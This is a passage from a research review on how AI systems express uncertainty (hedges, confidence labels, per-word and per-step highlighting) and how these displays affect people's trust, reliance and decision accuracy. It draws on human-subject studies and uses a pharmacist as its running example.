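Steyvers and colleagues tested the three-level rule by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, participants' confidence in these ratings was better calibrated than with the default explanations, and it better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used a system that followed the rule throughout. People who used such a system might learn what "somewhat sure" meant in practice, or they might stop noticing it.

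### Numbers and hedges

A number can express finer distinctions than a label, but its effect depends on how people interpret "85% confident" and on whether the number is accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people who saw a model's answers with people who also saw its stated confidence. Those who saw only the answers gave final answers that were 69.0% accurate, with an average self-reported confidence of 77.7%. Those who also saw the model's confidence were 69.9% accurate, with an average self-reported confidence of 84.5%. Showing the model's confidence therefore increased participants' overconfidence from about 9 to 15 percentage points.

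Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, expressed uncertainty in words instead. They cite research that people find this more intuitive, while even experts often misread numbers and charts. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. Some saw first-person hedges on half of the replies, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong.

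| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, which weakens the evidence for preferring first-person wording. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), while impersonal ones did not.

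Random hedges could raise accuracy only because the AI was wrong so often. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, a random hedge would have lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A developer should therefore add hedges only where a tested measure shows high uncertainty.

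*I'm Not Sure, But…* offers some evidence on whether users take the absence of a hedge as approval. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 32.8% of participants' answers were right in the group that saw impersonal hedges, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. In the group that saw first-person hedges, 43.6% were right, which may mean that these hedges made people more careful in general. These comparisons are exploratory, and the estimates are imprecise.

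Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". If a system lets the model choose its own phrases, people's reliance could therefore change even when the model's uncertainty doesn't. Using a fixed phrase for each level of uncertainty avoids this.

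Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends first-person phrases, including numeric ones such as "I am 60% confident that". It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test the wording with the system's actual users.

### One score for the answer, or one for each step or word

An AI system's reply about a drug may state a well-known fact in one sentence and a doubtful dose in the next. A single uncertainty score for the whole reply hides this difference, while a score for each step or word could show a pharmacist which parts to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed scores lead people to check more carefully.

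Their final sample was 192 people in the United States, almost all with at least a bachelor's degree and none with a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links to sources or search the web. There were four conditions, with 48 people in each:

- **No signal.** Participants saw only the reply and its links.
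- **Whole answer.** A red bar and a percentage showed the uncertainty that the model stated for its reply.
- **Steps.** A diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty, which the researchers then adjusted with a calibration method.
- **Words.** Red shading showed 1 minus the model's probability for each word, averaged over its tokens. Participants could see the exact value or change the threshold for highlighting.

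| | No signal | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right overall | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word-level highlighting significantly raised agreement with the AI. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right, and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. The gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. Agreement may have risen because fluent text consists mostly of high-probability words. A wrong answer may then have only a few red words, and the mostly unshaded text could look reassuring.

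None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, although the whole-answer scores were fairly informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty of 87% should mean the opposite answer is much more likely. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the uncertainty was above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right. Participants who saw the scores still agreed with the AI on 55.1% of the questions it got wrong. Showing "the answer is probably no" might have worked better than showing a confident yes with a high uncertainty score below it.

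Step-level scores led participants to check the AI's answers less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without a signal, and clicked links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. They also reported using the AI's answer more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. It may also have taken up time and attention they would otherwise have spent on the links.

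The size of the fall in clicks is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. For the step-level condition, the text gives click rates of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. These would average about 16%, half of the 31.8% reported overall. The results table instead gives 20.2% and 36.6%. One of its confidence intervals for clicks extends to 103.3%, so the table may count clicks per question rather than the share of questions with a click. The table still shows fewer link clicks with step-level scores than in any other condition, so these scores do seem to reduce clicks.

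The effect on confidence in the AI is also unclear. In one analysis, average confidence was lowest with step-level scores, but the conditions did not differ significantly. In a later, exploratory analysis, average confidence was highest with step-level scores and lowest with no signal.

The study can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the measure, because the whole-answer and step-level displays used stated confidence while the word-level display used token probabilities. The displays also looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that developers would normally use different methods at each level. The study therefore compares three realistic designs, and word-level highlights based on a better measure might have had a different effect.

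Some participants found the highlighted words a useful guide to what to check, but others called them "visual noise". Several did not understand how the system had calculated its uncertainty, which made the scores hard to act on.

### Highlighting code and translations

Highlights may be more useful to people who have to edit the text, because they can act on each one. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct flawed code from Codex, a 2022 model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the lowest-probability tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

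| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlights based on token probability gave programmers no benefit over code with no highlights. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on code likely to be edited than with the probability highlights, although the differences in tests passed were not significant. In one task, deleting an extra "0" was enough to pass the tests. The likely-edit method highlighted only that "0", while the probability method highlighted correct words such as "class" and "return". A model may also give a variable name a low probability because many other names would work.

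The researchers built the likely-edit highlights from corrections that six other programmers had made to the same code, so the highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment shows that accurate highlights can help, but to highlight new code, a developer would need a way to predict the edits. In interviews, participants strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could distract them and slow them down.

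*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with professional translators. In the main task, 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, earlier translators' corrections, or an uncertainty measure. For the uncertainty measure, the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and measured how much each token's log-probability varied.

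No kind of highlight consistently made the translators faster. With highlights, Italian translators edited more than twice as much text as without, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed meanings and changed numbers. Translators with any kind of highlight corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. Only the uncertainty-based method highlighted all 13 in both languages.

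Most of the translators did not think the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Even highlights based on other professionals' corrections got poor ratings. The study had only three translators for each combination of language and display, so individual habits could explain some of the differences. Still, a developer who relied on user ratings alone might have removed a feature that helped people catch serious errors.

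Highlighting fewer things may reduce the distraction. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) coloured only the measurements in an AI search tool's answers, based on token probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite its results as evidence that showing uncertainty can encourage appropriate reliance. The equivalent in the pharmacy would be to highlight only drug names, doses and intervals.

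### Signals in current products

Villavicencio and colleagues note that major chatbots warn users that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help the pharmacist decide which to check. AI search tools also use hedging phrases, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found such phrases poorly calibrated when models produced them unprompted.

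*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) mentions commercial tools for programmers that highlight tokens by their probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe such an option in OpenAI's playground, a web page where developers can try out models.

A company that builds its own display can show only what its model's interface provides. GPT-6 Astra's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, for example, so a developer can't shade words by them. Researchers are designing uncertainty indicators specifically for chatbots, as in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

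### What speaks for each format

| Format | What speaks for it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent action | The user has nothing extra to read | It can hide doubt that the user could have resolved |
| Error rate, such as "15 in 100 were wrong" | The user can compare it with the cost of a check | It needs labelled cases and new tests when the model or the questions change |
| Two or three fixed labels or phrases | They are easy to read, and people's confidence follows them | A long explanation can offset them |
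| First-person hedge | It reduced agreement with wrong answers | It can make people less willing to use the system |
| Split between sampled answers | It shows which alternatives to check | It looks reassuring when the model repeats an error |
| Score for each step | It shows which part of the reasoning is doubtful | People may study the scores instead of the sources |
| Highlighted words | They can direct an editor to serious errors | Token probability often marks harmless choices of wording |

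## When high uncertainty lowers trust

When an AI system shows more uncertainty, people usually think its answer is a little less likely to be right. The effect on their trust in the system is smaller and less consistent, and what they learn about its actual accuracy affects that trust much more. Mylrea and Robinson's claim that high entropy lowers trust therefore fits only part of the evidence. None of the relevant experiments tested the claim directly, because they showed people confidence labels, percentages, ranges or phrases rather than entropy values. The closest was a study of breast cancer diagnosis that showed clinicians the probability of each possible diagnosis, from which they could have calculated the entropy.

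To test whether high uncertainty lowers trust, researchers have to compare people who see high uncertainty with people who see low uncertainty. Many studies instead compare a warning with no warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who read structured information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for 116 people who did not read it. This shows that a general warning can lower trust, but the warning did not vary with the chatbot's uncertainty.

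*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in a chatbot's answer to evidence from research papers. In a study of 26 people, participants trusted the chatbot less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly.

### High and low confidence in everyday answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues combined interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with regular AI users in the United States.

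In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview. A pharmacist who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" is likely to check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

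In the survey of 1,000 adults, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal advice and 72% for financial planning. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer, and looking for more information online was the most common.

In the experiment, 5,151 adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about the dose of labetalol (a drug for high blood pressure), caring for a snake plant or calculating an acceleration. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most also saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer with links to sources. The rest saw sources alone or no indicator. The confidence level did not depend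 on whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw high confidence and 3.62 when they saw low confidence. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so confidence influenced people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. The types of indicator had differed slightly in their effect on trust before this, but no longer did so significantly. (This comparison combined high and low confidence, so it does not show that the confidence level stopped mattering.)

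Trust fell most when a wrong answer came with high confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Part of this difference may be because people who saw high confidence started with more trust and so had more to lose. After allowing for the other factors, whether the answer was right accounted for about 46% of the variation in how trust changed, and the confidence level for about 0.4%.

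Participants had little reason to think carefully about the confidence indicator, because they saw a static screenshot and had no decision to make. The effect could be larger in real use. Each participant also saw only one answer, so nobody could compare a confident answer with an unsure one or learn whether the chatbot's confidence was reliable.

### Clinicians and low-confidence diagnoses

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, on a task closer to their work. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They diagnosed ten images without help, then ten with a suggestion from an AI model that was 81% accurate overall. For another 30 images, they also saw the model's probability for each diagnosis. For the last 20 of these, the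 system also marked the suspected tumour.

Rezaeian and colleagues counted confidence as low if the highest probability was below 90%. With three possible diagnoses, a top probability of 90% corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 to 0.57 bits, depending on how the other 10% is divided. The clinicians rated trust and agreement on five-point scales. The table shows how their responses to suggestions with probabilities differed from their responses to suggestions without them.

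| Measure | No probabilities | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.03 | −0.163 | +0.103 (not significant) |
| Agreement with the suggestion | 3.22 | −0.186 | +0.108 (not significant) |
| Time to diagnose (no unit given) | 0.260 | +0.131 | −0.012 (not significant) |

When confidence was low, trust and agreement were each 5% to 6% lower, and diagnosis took about 50% longer. The abstract describes a substantial increase in trust when confidence was high, but the increase reported in the results was not significant.

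These differences may not be due to the displayed probabilities. Images that were difficult for the model were probably harder for people too, so clinicians may have doubted a suggestion because of what they saw. Everyone also saw the suggestions without probabilities first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to overreliance. This result may rest on a misprint. They report a significant effect of −0.015 for high confidence and a much larger but nonsignificant effect of −0.087 for low confidence. For both to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second. If the two p-values were accidentally swapped, the estimates would be about equally precise, and only low confidence would have a significant effect.

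### Confidence compared with a record of accuracy

People who use a system regularly also learn how often it is right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the effects of a model's confidence and accuracy on 1,224 people recruited online. For each of 40 speed dates, participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and then made a final prediction.

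The model differed between groups in three ways. On every date, its confidence was either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Its stated accuracy on earlier data was 60% or 90%. It was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates, and participants learned this score before they started the last 20. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each difference affected people's responses to the last 20 dates.

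| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final prediction matched the model's | No effect found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing | No effect found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No effect found | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

The model's confidence therefore changed what people believed about a prediction without changing how much they said they trusted the model. Rechkemmer and Yin also found no effect on self-reported trust during the first 20 dates, before participants knew the model's score. They found weak evidence that people followed a more confident model slightly more often at that stage.

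One possible explanation is that people follow a model whenever their belief in its prediction passes some threshold. If someone's threshold is 60%, raising their belief from 70% to 77% wouldn't change whether they follow it. Another is that participants anchored on the confidence figure they had just seen, because they then had to state their own belief on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Each participant in the experiment saw only high or only low confidence throughout, whereas the pharmacist's system is confident about one answer and unsure about the next. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and others in which people did trust a model more when its confidence in a prediction was higher. Their own results may also depend on the low stakes of predicting a stranger's date.

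### Uncertainty about facts and statistics

Some of the largest experiments on uncertainty and trust involved no AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Participants read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

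Across the four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal statement and hardly at all with the range. One reason may be that the range shows how far off the number could be, while the verbal statement does not.

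The second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Some participants saw a range half or twice as wide as the original, and others read "slightly" or "a lot" in place of "somewhat". Participants trusted the number more with the smallest amount of uncertainty than with the middle amount (4.06 against 3.75 on a seven-point scale), but trust with the largest amount did not differ significantly from either. People therefore responded more to whether uncertainty was stated than to how large it was. They may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide for an unemployment figure, just as a pharmacist may not know whether an entropy of 0.8 bits is high.

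Readers of the BBC article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem more uncertain but did not significantly lower trust in it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

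A low-confidence label might likewise make a pharmacist doubt one answer without making them trust the system less. The comparison is limited because an unemployment estimate with a margin of error is still approximately right, while an AI system's answer about a drug may be completely wrong.

### Conditions that might change the effect

Villavicencio and colleagues note that earlier studies found that the effect of uncertainty on trust depends on the user's background, the task and how the system presents the uncertainty. The evidence varies for six conditions under which high uncertainty may lower trust.

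Evidence supports the idea that people must notice a signal of high uncertainty for it to lower their trust, but is mixed on whether they must also understand it. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" to a number, people did not see it as more uncertain, and their trust did not fall. In another of their experiments, an exploratory analysis suggested that the uncertainty message lowered trust entirely by making the number seem more uncertain.

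It is less clear whether people also need to understand the signal. Someone who misreads "30% confident" as meaning that 30% of the answer is accurate will still trust the answer less. But Rechkemmer and Yin cite work by Suresh and others in which people's ability to match their trust to a model's confidence varied with their mathematical and logical skills. A more direct test would be to explain the score to one group and leave another to guess what it means.

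Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbot errors. About 11% of those who used chatbots said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted the information completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct.

Warren and colleagues found that people trusted medical answers less than answers about gardening or mathematics. They suggest that confidence indicators also had less effect on medical questions, but the effect of high versus low confidence did not differ significantly between topics. Participants were not going to act on the answers, so the stakes were hypothetical for every topic.

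Evidence is mixed on whether the user's expertise changes how uncertainty affects trust. An expert can compare the system's uncertainty with their own judgement, while a novice may have nothing else to rely on. Clinicians reported less trust when the AI's confidence was low, but Rechkemmer and Yin found no such effect in members of the public. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to expertise. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening, in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more education were more accepting of the uncertainty. Education is not the same as expertise, so a better test would show the same answers and scores to pharmacists and to patients.

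Experiments support the idea that people's experience of a system's accuracy affects how much they trust it. In the speed-dating experiment, the model's observed accuracy affected trust and switching far more than its confidence did. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), an earlier set of experiments, also found that trust depends on observed accuracy. But in both the speed-dating and chatbot-screenshot experiments, the researchers told participants how the AI had done. A pharmacist who accepts an AI's answer without checking it may never find out whether it was right.

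A short record can also mislead. A system that is right 80% of the time will usually get 13 to 19 of its first 20 answers right (65% to 95%). If its confidence scores are well calibrated, a pharmacist who ignores them after a lucky start loses useful information.

Evidence supports an effect of earlier confident errors on trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) measured people's trust in an AI system through the bets they placed, and varied how many wrong answers the system gave with high confidence.

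| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

A single confident error did not significantly reduce trust right away, but three or more did, and bets remained lower in the later questions. Right answers with low confidence reduced trust less. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed expected to react in the same way. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while one said of a confident error, "I'll be very mad."

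Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots may do better to express too little confidence than too much. For the pharmacy, this would mean more unnecessary checks, so it is worthwhile only if the lost trust would do more harm than the extra work. Not everyone reacts strongly to errors. Ryser and colleagues asked people how experiencing a chatbot's false statements had affected their trust, and 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

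**Whether high uncertainty lowers trust is untested in tasks where people want variety, such as creative work.** In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 42% of people thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in role-play, entertainment or games, about half the figure for health advice. This suggests that people care less about confidence when there is no right answer, but it does not show how seeing high uncertainty would affect their trust. Researchers could test this by giving the same people story ideas and drug doses from one system, varying the uncertainty shown with each, and comparing the changes in trust.

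### Cases where admitting uncertainty raised trust

Trust sometimes rises when a system shows its uncertainty. Researchers had already found that people trust a badly performing model more when its confidence is accurate. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, in which people monitored poorly performing models that classified images. When a model gave low confidence to images of a kind it had not been trained on, participants thought better of how it worked, but they did worse on the task.

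Rechkemmer and Yin describe conflicting results from older devices that adapt to their surroundings. In some studies, showing the device's confidence increased users' trust. In another, low confidence made users aware of the device's limits and reduced their trust. Both effects can occur with the same device if users appreciate seeing its confidence but trust it less when that confidence is low. Warren and colleagues cite a newer experiment by Do and others in which highlighting parts of a chatbot's answer according to how factual they were increased trust, compared with plain text.

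Admitting uncertainty can also seem honest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes several studies in which a government gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25% and 49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Average trust could therefore stay the same even though many people's trust had risen or fallen.

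In most of these cases, people gained trust in the system or the source because it was open about uncertainty. None of them shows that people trust a particular answer more when its uncertainty is higher.

### The theory of asymmetric uncertainty regulation

In *Asymmetric uncertainty regulation in human–artificial intelligence interaction*, Abbaspour, Vaghefi and colleagues (2026) propose a model of how a person and an AI system work together. They argue that the AI's entropy should fall quickly as evidence arrives, while the person should stay somewhat uncertain and so remain open to alternatives. The work is theoretical, and its examples use invented numbers. They say it should not be read as an alternative theory of trust.

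The model follows two quantities over time, the entropy of the AI's predictions (H_A) and the entropy of the person's choices (H_H). Without random fluctuations, they change at these rates:

dH_A/dt = −λ_A H_A + γ H_H

dH_H/dt = δ H_A − λ_H H_H + η

The constants λ_A and λ_H are the rates at which the AI and the person become more certain. γ is the effect of the person's uncertainty on the AI's, and δ is the reverse effect. η is the steady rate at which new human uncertainty arises, for example from changing preferences or new interpretations of the facts.

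The two entropies settle only if m = λ_A λ_H − γδ is above zero, which means that each side's tendency to become more certain has to outweigh the uncertainty they pass back and forth. The person's entropy then settles at λ_A η/m, and the AI's at γη/m. In an example about nutrition advice, Abbaspour and colleagues choose λ_A = 1.20, λ_H = 0.15, γ = 0.10, δ = 0.02 and η = 0.205. These values give m = 0.178, a human entropy of about 1.38 and an AI entropy of about 0.12.

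In this model, a less certain AI makes the person less certain too, but this does not mean that the person trusts the AI less. A separate formula, which comes closer to measuring reliance, defines the AI's influence on the final decision as c_A/(c_A + c_H), where c_A and c_H are the confidence of the AI and the person. If the person's confidence is 0.6, a fall in the AI's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces its influence from 60% to 50%. Abbaspour and colleagues offer this as one practical way to define influence, and have not fitted it to real decisions.

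Researchers could test the equations by asking pharmacists to assign probabilities to several treatments before and after seeing an AI's predictions. By randomly varying the entropy of those predictions, the researchers could estimate δ and measure whether high entropy lowers trust. Over repeated sessions, the entropy of the pharmacists' probabilities should stay above zero, and should fluctuate more and recover more slowly as m approaches zero.

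The theory's main practical claim is that teams adapt better to new conditions when the human members keep some uncertainty. Researchers could test this by giving unfamiliar cases to teams that had kept some uncertainty and to teams in which both the person and the AI had become nearly certain. Abbaspour and colleagues accept that it would challenge the theory if the nearly certain teams did just as well. But they say that if entropy failed to predict the quality of decisions, that would not by itself refute the theory. Researchers would therefore need to specify in advance which results would count against it.

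## Testing whether people make better decisions

A display can change how much people trust or rely on an AI system without improving their decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues found this when they tested word highlights. A pharmacy that adopts an uncertainty display needs evidence that its staff accept more right answers, or catch more wrong ones, with the display than without it.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Interventions such as explanations improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. They argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements, partly because someone may trust a system simply for agreeing with them.

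### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often people agree with an AI system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because they might have given the same answer without it. Most of the studies in the review therefore recorded each person's answer before and after they saw the AI's. Cases where the first answer differs from the AI's matter most.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses three measures for these cases. The switch rate is how often the person changes to the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person doesn't switch to. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts successes instead: how often people switch when the AI is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

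In an invented example, a pharmacist disagrees with the AI on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 18 of them. The table compares two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right answer (out of 18) | 10 | 6 |
| Switches to a wrong answer (out of 12) | 2 | 6 |
| Switch rate | 40% | 40% |
| Change in number of right answers | +8 | 0 |

Both displays have the same switch rate, but only display A helps. A study that reported only the switch rate or only a trust rating could miss this difference.

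*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a person's actual results with a benchmark in which they follow the AI over their own judgement just as often, but in the cases where the AI's expected advantage is largest. The difference is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which is separate from any loss from following it too often or too rarely.

Asking people for a first answer may make them think harder than usual or defend what they have already said. In practice, a busy pharmacist might see the AI's answer immediately. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the AI's answer at once and comparing separate groups. They then can't see when people switch answers, but they can still count how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

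### An invented example with 100 cases

Even a good uncertainty measure improves decisions only if a person can do better than the AI on the cases the measure flags. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 with low uncertainty and 20 with high uncertainty. It gets 95% of the 80 right and 55% of the 20. A person accepts its answers to the 80 and decides the 20 alone. This is better than accepting all 100 answers only if the person gets more than 11 of the 20 right.

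| Who decides the 20 uncertain cases | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 76 | 11 | 87 |
| A person who is right on 75% of them | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| A person who is right on 50% of them | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| A reference book that is always right | 76 | 20 | 96 |

Every row uses the same uncertainty measure and still contains the four confident errors. The measure helps if the person is right on more than 55% of the uncertain cases and does harm if they are right on fewer. The person's overall accuracy is not enough to predict which will happen, because questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

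### When people struggle with the same cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and roughly how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much. Half also saw how often the model was right about similar people, a figure based on its well-calibrated probabilities.

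As the designers of the confidence figures had hoped, people relied on the model more when its confidence was high, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But their decisions were no more accurate. The people and the model were about equally good at the task and tended to do worse on the same cases, so when people doubted the model on those cases, their own judgment was no better. In the 100-case example, this corresponds to a person who is right on about 55% of the uncertain cases.

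Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a task on which people could match the model's accuracy. They cite an earlier experiment on detecting deception in which the model was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people accept more of the model's answers will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot errors. Their own experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

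*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of science and engineering students. In one, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

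In the second study, 100 students each tried ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but none of the additions improved scores significantly over the answer alone.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated how well a simple rule would have performed in the probability group. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, while the students got 60.5%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the students did not fully use. The calculation reused the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on a new group.

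The third study used logic questions from the law school admission test, with 20 students in each group. ChatGPT-5 again answered six of ten questions correctly.

| What students saw | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Right overall | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
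| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

Here the probabilities did not help. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so they were a poor guide to which answers to doubt. The AI's explanations worked much better, and only the group that saw them beat the AI's 60%. A written argument may be easier to check in a logic question than in a visual puzzle, but the two studies also used different models, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

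### Accuracy on similar cases

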